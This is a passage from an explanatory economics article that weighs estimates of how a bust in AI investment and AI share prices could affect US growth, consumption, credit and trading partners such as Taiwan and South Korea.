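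The Sahm rule may make the opposite error in 2026 and be slower than usual to detect a weakening job market, because the unemployment rate falls when unemployed people stop looking for work. Suppose 7.3 million of 172.9 million people in the workforce are unemployed, a rate of 4.2 percent. If 400,000 of them stop looking, the rate drops to 4.0 percent, although nobody has found a job. James Knightley, the ING economist, thought this explained most of the fall in the rate in November.

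### The November jobs report

The economy lost 6,000 jobs in November after gaining 144,000 in October. Economists had expected a gain of 85,000 in November. Private employers added 6,000 jobs, so government employment fell by about 12,000.

Payrolls and unemployment can move in different directions because they come from separate surveys, one of employers and one of households. The monthly payroll change has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs either way, so November could have brought modest growth or real losses. Payrolls grew by an average of 69,000 a month in October and November. They had also fallen in the summer and then recovered.

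Other evidence from early December included weak wage growth, but also a separate survey that showed consumer sentiment improving again, according to The Straits Times.

After the report, most investors still seemed to expect the economy to keep growing. Central banks seldom raise rates in a recession, and futures prices still implied a 95 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate by a quarter of a point at its meeting on 8 and 9 December. They also implied two more rises in 2027, down from three before the report.

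Economists' recession forecasts are not very reliable. In October 2022, economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the chance of a recession within a year at 63 percent, but none came. Most professional forecasters also failed to predict the 2001 recession.

The details of the jobs report are more informative about AI than the total. Knightley called construction and manufacturing "the only real areas of encouragement". As of November, those industries had not lost jobs, though they would probably be among the first to do so if AI companies cut their investment, because they build data centres and make equipment for them.

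## Models of what an AI bust would do to the economy

The historical odds are only a rough guide to an AI bust because they come from falls in share prices with many different causes. Economists can instead estimate how much the boom has added to spending and how much of that a bust would remove. In November 2026, Krugman (2026) wrote in *After the Bubble Bursts* that a burst AI bubble would "almost surely" cause a recession, but a day later Furman reported that his simulation of a reversal showed slower growth and "nothing resembling a recession".

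A bust could reach the rest of the economy in four ways. Companies would build fewer data centres, shareholders would feel poorer and spend less, lenders would become more cautious, and uncertainty would lead people to put off large purchases. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute named the first two, investment and share wealth, when he explained how AI might be keeping the United States out of recession. Most published estimates cover only those two.

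### Why imported chips add little to GDP

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians usually calculate it by adding up what people buy and subtracting imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

If an American cloud company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million and American GDP doesn't change. The GDP formula subtracts imports only to remove foreign production already included in investment. If the company spends the $100 million on a building instead, and the builder imports $10 million of materials, GDP rises by $90 million.

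The same arithmetic applies when the company stops buying. Cancelling the building cuts American GDP by $90 million and eliminates the builders' jobs, but cancelling the servers has no direct effect on GDP.

Furman assumes that the United States imports 75 percent of the extra equipment and construction, including close to 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and 10 percent of the construction. With spending 1.3 percent of GDP above trend, American producers supply only about 0.3 percentage points of that extra spending. He thinks the import share could be even higher. But if it were only 50 percent, a return to trend would directly reduce GDP by 0.65 percent, twice as much as he assumes.

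Menzie Chinn of the University of Wisconsin cautions in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) that lower investment and lower imports nearly cancel out only if their knock-on effects are about the same size. Lost investment has knock-on effects because builders who lose their jobs also spend less.

### Furman's simulation

Furman compared the economy with and without the AI boom. He used FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff have relied on for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996.

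| What Furman simulated | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building alone, by the third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Building and the share boom together, by the same date | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Building alone, steady at 1.6% of GDP above trend, by the end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Building alone, growing by another 0.5% of GDP a year, by the end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

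The 0.3 percent gain from building almost exactly matches the result of the import arithmetic, so other effects must roughly cancel out. Builders and engineers spend their earnings, which raises GDP. But the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which hold back homebuilding.

The model is nearly symmetric, so a bust would take away about as much as the boom added, but faster. If building returned to trend and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. An economy on course to grow 2 percent a year would still grow 1.5 percent and then 1.75 percent. Unemployment would rise by roughly 0.3 percentage points, too little to trigger the Sahm rule.

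Furman calls the simulation "just one model, not the definitive truth". Its weakest assumption is probably that a bust would mirror a boom. A neocloud (a company that rents out AI computing power) that borrows a bit more each quarter during a boom may be unable to borrow at all in a bust, and its builders may have to stop work within weeks. People in the simulation also don't panic, because they form expectations from past patterns.

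If a bust came later, there would be more investment to lose. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could require 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032, compared with about 2.5 percent now. On the fastest path in the table, the direct contribution of building would more than double by the end of 2028.

### How lower share prices reduce spending

Economists measure the wealth effect by how many cents people cut from their yearly spending for each dollar of wealth they lose. In a Banque de France study, *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, Bigot and Espic (2026) estimated how American consumption responded to income, benefits, credit, unemployment and wealth between 1990 and 2019. They applied the model to 2025, when consumption grew 2.1 percent despite new tariffs and high inflation. They attributed about half of that growth to rising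 wealth, close to its contribution just before the 2008 crisis.

Chinn puts the wealth effect behind the estimate at 2.7 cents of annual spending per dollar of wealth. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in share values, about what American shares lost in the first week of November 2026, would cut spending by $81 billion a year.

Households spend about $22.5 trillion a year, so an $81 billion cut would reduce consumption by 0.36 percent. That would slow consumption growth from 2.5 percent, its rate over the year to the third quarter, to about 2.1 percent. Chinn concludes that the wealth effect of such a loss would not make GDP shrink, other things being equal.

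The cut also slows growth only once. Spending can then grow at its old rate, though it stays $81 billion below its old path. In Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), Chinn warns that the damage would be much more noticeable if trend growth slowed too. If consumption grew 1.5 percent a year instead of 2.5 percent for three years, yearly spending would end up about $700 billion lower.

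### Why estimates range from 1 to 5 cents

Share prices and spending both rise when people expect higher incomes, so simply comparing the two exaggerates the wealth effect. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, avoided much of this problem by comparing places within the United States. If the average household owns $200,000 of shares in one county and $50,000 in another, a 10 percent rise in share prices adds $20,000 to its wealth in the first county and $5,000 in the second. If restaurants and hairdressers then hire more people in the first county, share wealth is the likely reason.

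Employment rose in businesses that serve local customers but not in industries that sell nationwide, whose sales should not depend on local wealth. The results imply that people spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each additional dollar of wealth.

The effect of a fall in share prices on spending also depends on who owns the shares. Someone with $20 million can lose a tenth of it and live as before, but a retiree with $200,000 may cancel a holiday. Poterba and Samwick (1995), in *Stock Ownership Patterns, Stock Market Fluctuations, and Consumption*, raised this question about the textbook figure of 4 cents per dollar, which is applied to all wealth alike. If the rich cut spending by 2 cents per dollar lost and everyone else by 10, the average cut is 3.6 cents when the rich own 80 percent of shares and 2.8 cents when they own 90 percent. Research by Beach, Gamber and Moran at the Federal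 Reserve, which Chinn cites, found a similar decline, from 3.4 cents in 2000 to 2.6 cents in 2019.

Oxford Economics found the opposite trend, putting the effect at 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010 (Fortune, 2025). The 2010 figure may have been low because many households were still paying off debts from the housing bust.

Furman now argues for only 1 cent. His reasoning, as Baker (2026) summarises it in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, is that share wealth has risen enormously since the pandemic, yet consumption is not unusually large relative to GDP. If Furman is right, his simulation of 9 November probably overstates how much the share boom added, and a bust would subtract less.

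Some evidence points against such a low figure. Real disposable income grew only about 1 percent a year in the two years to mid-2026, about half as fast as consumption. Households must therefore have been saving less, as they would if rising share prices made them feel richer. Labour's share of output has also fallen to a record low, which would normally reduce consumption as a share of GDP, but stock market wealth may have prevented that.

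Baker, an economist who has long warned of an AI bubble, suggests that some of the missing spending went into houses. National accounts treat buying a home as investment rather than consumption. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying has risen about 20 percent more than the cost of renting. If owners think of the extra cost as spending, consumption is $530 billion a year (1.6 percent of GDP) higher than the official figure. Baker calls the idea speculative. If it is right, an AI bust would be more dangerous, because falling share prices could bring down house prices too.

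The choice of estimate changes the result of a $3 trillion loss by a factor of five.

| Source of the estimate | Cents per dollar | Yearly cut in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Furman, for the years since the pandemic | 1 | $30bn |
| Beach, Gamber and Moran, for 2019 | 2.6 | $78bn |
| Bigot and Espic, as cited by Chinn | 2.7 | $81bn |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 | $96bn |
| Textbook figure in Poterba and Samwick | 4 | $120bn |
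| Oxford Economics, 2025 | 5 | $150bn |

### The Atlanta Fed's scenarios

Three trillion dollars is a small loss by the standards of past busts. Mitra and Rapach, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, examined falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500. They combined data on household wealth, the part of it held in shares, and the spending response per dollar. The basic calculation is:

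Percentage cut in consumption = m × (S/C) × d

Here m is the wealth effect per dollar, S is the value of shares, C is yearly consumption and d is the percentage fall in share prices. Mitra and Rapach project cuts in consumption that are "sizable by historical standards" and large enough to matter for the business cycle.

They also find that consumption has become more sensitive to the stock market, despite the decline in cents per dollar. This can happen because the effect also depends on the value of shares relative to consumption. In the formula, if m falls from 3.4 to 2.6 cents while shares rise from 2 to 3.5 times yearly consumption, a 10 percent fall in prices cuts consumption by 0.91 percent instead of 0.68 percent. Chinn estimates that shares and share funds now make up 31 percent of households' net worth, compared with 26 percent in 2000.

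The next table applies the formula to the three falls. It is a rough illustration, not Mitra and Rapach's own results. Baker equates a 30 percent fall with a $24 trillion loss, which values the whole market at $80 trillion.

| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Cut in consumption at 1 cent | At 2.7 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $20tn | 0.9% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| 35% | $28tn | 1.2% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
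| 50% | $40tn | 1.8% | 4.8% | 8.9% |

If households cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, a 25 percent fall in the market would be enough to stop consumption growing for about a year. If the cut is only 1 cent, consumption would keep growing even after a 50 percent fall. These figures overstate the effect on American households because foreigners own part of the market.

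The actual fall in autumn 2026 was far smaller. On 4 December the S&P 500 was 7 percent below its record. A similar fall across the whole market would erase about $5.6 trillion. If households spend 2.7 cents less per year for each dollar lost, yearly spending would fall by $150 billion, or 0.7 percent. The drop may be smaller than that, because many households had probably not yet adjusted their spending to October's record prices.

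### When lenders pull back

Cautious lenders can do more damage now than early in the boom, when the major AI companies hardly needed to borrow. Some of the companies' obligations are also hard to see because, according to Liberty Street Economics, hundreds of billions of dollars in future lease payments won't appear on their balance sheets for years.

A modest rise in borrowing costs has not stopped AI suppliers from borrowing. *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) compared companies that borrowed from the same large American banks. From early 2023, credit for investment grew about 6 percent more for companies in industries supplying the AI buildout than for other borrowers, even though their interest rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. The danger is therefore greater if lenders refuse to lend, or charge rates like those CoreWeave faced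 in October.

Credit losses can also hurt companies outside AI. A private credit fund that loses $1 billion on data centres has less to lend to a hospital group. Gilchrist and Zakrajšek found that a modest rise in lenders' caution was followed by a half-percent loss of GDP, which is roughly Furman's estimate of the first-year loss from the end of the AI boom. The two estimates partly overlap, because tighter credit lowers GDP partly by reducing investment and share prices.

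### Why uncertainty delays investment

Even a company that can borrow easily may wait to invest. The table shows a factory that costs $10 million to build and has two equally likely outcomes. If the company waits a year, it learns which outcome is coming and builds only if the factory will be worth its cost. Money received a year later is worth 5 percent less.

| | Value if things go well | Value if they go badly | Expected gain from building now | Expected gain from waiting |
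|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm times | $11.5m | $10.5m | $1.0m | $0.95m |
| Uncertain times | $14m | $8m | $1.0m | $1.9m |

The factory's average value is $11 million in both rows, but the company builds immediately only in calm times. Households similarly put off buying cars in uncertain times, as they did after the crash of 1929.

Companies that wait can still build later, so some of the investment comes back when the uncertainty clears. But a recession can begin if enough companies wait during the same few months. Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026) warned during the November sell-off that falling shares could hold back business investment too. Chinn expects growth to stay positive based on his wealth calculation, but he is unsure, because a disorderly fall in the markets would raise uncertainty and reduce demand further.

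### Why Capital Economics expects no recession

EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports an estimate by Neil Shearing, the firm's chief economist, that a pullback in AI investment could reduce American growth by about 0.3 percentage points. That is close to Furman's estimate of what building alone has added to growth.

His colleague Stephen Brown thinks the decline would also be gradual. Data centres take a long time to build, so developers would probably finish those already under construction as long as customers kept using more AI. Technology companies have hired few people during the boom, so they have fewer jobs to cut. The firm expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to fall in 2028.

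Brown's argument depends on demand for AI holding up. If customers stopped increasing their spending, the owner of a half-finished data centre might save money by abandoning it.

The 0.3-point estimate also seems to leave out most of the wealth effect, which Brown lists as a separate risk. Capital Economics forecasts a 17 percent fall in share prices, which would erase $13.6 trillion from an $80 trillion market. If people cut yearly spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $367 billion, or 1.1 percent of GDP. At Furman's 1 cent, it would fall by 0.4 percent of GDP.

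### The case for a recession

Baker reaches a gloomier conclusion than Furman mainly because he assumes a larger fall in share prices. In his example, the market falls 30 percent and households lose $24 trillion. If they cut annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, they spend $720 billion less a year, a little over 2 percent of GDP. Baker thinks that this, together with a collapse in AI investment, would almost certainly cause a recession. In Furman's simulation, the share boom accounts for only about 0.3 percent of GDP.

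The next table compares a mild bust with a severe one. Both scenarios assume that 75 percent of the lost investment would have been spent on imports and that consumer spending falls by 2.7 cents per dollar of lost wealth.

| Loss, as a share of GDP | Mild bust | Severe bust |
|---|---|---|
| Investment returns to trend from 1.3% or 1.6% of GDP above it | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Households lose $3tn or $24tn | 0.2% | 1.9% |
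| Lenders become more cautious in general | None | 0.5% |
| Total | About 0.6% | About 2.8% |

In an economy otherwise growing 2 percent a year, the severe bust would shrink GDP by about 0.8 percent if all the losses came in one year. If the losses were spread evenly over two years, GDP would still grow about 0.6 percent a year. The estimate of total losses in the severe bust is probably too high, because some of the goods households stop buying would have been imports and because the credit loss overlaps with the other losses. The estimate also leaves out uncertainty, which would make the bust worse, and interest-rate cuts, which would soften it.

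Consumer spending is also unusually concentrated. Moody's estimated that the top 10 percent of earners accounted for half of it in mid-2025, Fortune reported. If they cut back by 5 percent, total spending would fall by about $560 billion, or 1.7 percent of GDP. Much of what they buy, such as travel and restaurant meals, is easy to postpone. Mark Zandi of Moody's warned in June that the economy depended on the richest fifth of households and therefore on share prices (Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*).

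Concentrated stock ownership normally makes the average wealth effect smaller, because rich shareholders cut spending by less per dollar lost than other shareholders do. But if a large loss frightens them, a small number of households can slow the whole economy.

Officials may not see financial trouble coming. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, argues that the Fed doesn't clearly know who would bear the losses from a bust. Its FRB/US model is based on typical past behaviour and can't simulate the failure of a particular insurer or credit fund, so it could miss the event that matters most.

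Several shocks could also arrive together. Brown lists restrictions on data-centre building as a separate threat to investment, and EconoTimes reported in November that the governor-elect of Texas wanted to pause new construction. New restrictions could cut building, share prices and lending at the same time. A supplier that lost its orders could normally borrow until business recovered, but not if its bank was also cutting lending.

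A recession could speed up job losses to AI. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) draws on research showing that companies often automate more during downturns. Software might then have taken over laid-off workers' tasks by the time employers started hiring again. This would further slow a recovery that Krugman already expects to be slow, with unemployment staying high for years even if the recession itself were short.

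Asset managers have reached similar conclusions. Aberdeen Investments does not expect the bubble to burst, but thinks that a burst would cause a US recession like the one in 2001. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s view that the size of the damage "remains a live debate".

### What the Federal Reserve could do

In 2001 the Federal Reserve could respond to the bust with deep rate cuts, but in early December 2026 investors expected it to raise rates at its next meeting. EconoTimes reported in November that October's inflation figures had drawn attention to the possibility of an even larger increase.

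Falling share prices have usually led to lower interest rates, a pattern investors call the "Fed put", after a contract that insures its owner against falling prices. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen (2020), in *The Economics of the Fed Put*, found that weak stock returns had predicted easier policy since the mid-1990s. They also found that negative mentions of the stock market in the central bank's documents tended to precede rate cuts. Policymakers cared about share prices mainly because of their effect on consumption.

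The study appeared in March 2020, before high inflation returned. A central bank that must reduce inflation has a reason to wait before easing policy, especially if share prices might recover within weeks. Duprey (2026), in *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat*, reported that the president of the New York Fed thought AI spending itself was pushing the central bank towards tighter policy.

A bust would gradually remove some of the boom's upward pressure on interest rates and prices. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that data-centre investment and spending by richer households both push interest rates up, though weak housing investment has offset the effect of data centres for now. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the boom has raised the price of memory chips and other inputs to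 data centres. If data-centre construction slowed, those prices should ease and interest rates could fall, which would help homebuilders. But new houses take many months to plan and build, so contractors could lose data-centre work well before housing replaced it.

Furman's result is mild even though he assumes that the central bank cuts rates more slowly than it did in 2001. In his model, the bank follows an inertial rule, changing rates gradually. In a common version of this rule, it moves 15 percent of the way each quarter towards the rate implied by inflation and output. If a bust lowered that rate by one percentage point, the bank would have cut by only 0.15 points after three months and about 0.5 points after a year.

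The simulation assumes that policy responds in the right direction. If the bank kept raising rates into 2027 because inflation was still too high, the economy would do worse than Furman's figures suggest. Krugman expects the policy response to be inadequate.

The model by Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan gives a reason to keep fighting inflation during the boom. It includes the productivity J-curve, so spending and inflation rise before productivity does. Aggressive interest rate rises reduce output and hours worked in the short run but barely slow adoption of the technology. Much of the harm falls on workers in other industries.

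EconoTimes' *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh in mid-November described scenarios ranging from stronger productivity to higher unemployment. Faster productivity growth would hold down costs and leave more room for rate cuts.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Imports protect American GDP because, if American companies stop buying servers, the lost production reduces GDP in the places that make them. Shearing therefore expects Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more than the United States. He points out that American factories made more of the equipment during the dot-com boom, so the United States was more exposed in 2001.

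In a hypothetical case, American companies cut their equipment imports by $100 billion a year, including $40 billion from Taiwan. If 60 percent of that $40 billion would have stayed in Taiwan as wages and profits, Taiwan loses $24 billion a year, more than 2 percent of its roughly $1 trillion economy. The drop in imports does not directly reduce American GDP.

South Korea's exposure comes largely from memory chips, whose prices swing sharply. If a manufacturer sells 20 percent fewer chips and the price falls 25 percent, its revenue drops 40 percent. The price increases found by Carollo and colleagues have helped Korean chipmakers during the boom but could disappear quickly in a bust.

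The gains have spread beyond these two countries. In July 2026 Capital Economics described the boom as a "bonanza" for electronics manufacturers across Asia. Mexico also exports a lot of AI equipment but keeps only about a third of the value, because it imports most of the parts. A cancelled $100 million order would therefore cost Mexico about $33 million and its foreign suppliers the rest.

Households outside the United States are generally less exposed to share prices. Bigot and Espic note that shares made up nearly 40 percent of gross household wealth in the United States in 2025, compared with 15 percent in France. An American bust would hurt Europe more through lost exports than through falling share prices.

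The IMF has ranked the end of the AI boom among the biggest risks to the world economy, according to GlobalMarkets' *US and world economy at risk from AI bust*. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter financial conditions, would cut world growth by about 0.4 percentage points. In its October 2026 report on financial stability, it warned that weaker AI investment or profits could lower the value of assets tied to the industry.

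### Assumptions and results

The forecasts differ partly because they describe busts of different sizes.

| Analysis | Main assumptions | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | Building returns to trend, AI share gains disappear, 75% of the extra investment is imported | Growth about 0.5 points lower in the first year and 0.25 in the second, no recession |
| Chinn, on Econbrowser | Shares lose $3tn and do not recover, wealth effect of 2.7 cents | About $81bn less spending a year, growth stays positive unless uncertainty rises sharply |
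| Capital Economics, in EconoTimes | AI investment falls but demand for AI stays firm | Growth about 0.3 points lower, no recession |
| Mitra and Rapach | S&P 500 falls by 25%, 35% or 50% | Cuts in consumption that are large by historical standards |
| Baker | Shares fall 30%, wealth effect of 3 cents, AI investment collapses | $720bn less spending a year, almost certainly a recession |
| Aberdeen Investments | The bubble bursts, which is not its main forecast | A recession resembling that of 2001 |
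| Krugman | The bubble bursts and the policy response is inadequate | Almost surely a recession, probably worse than in 2001, with a slow recovery |
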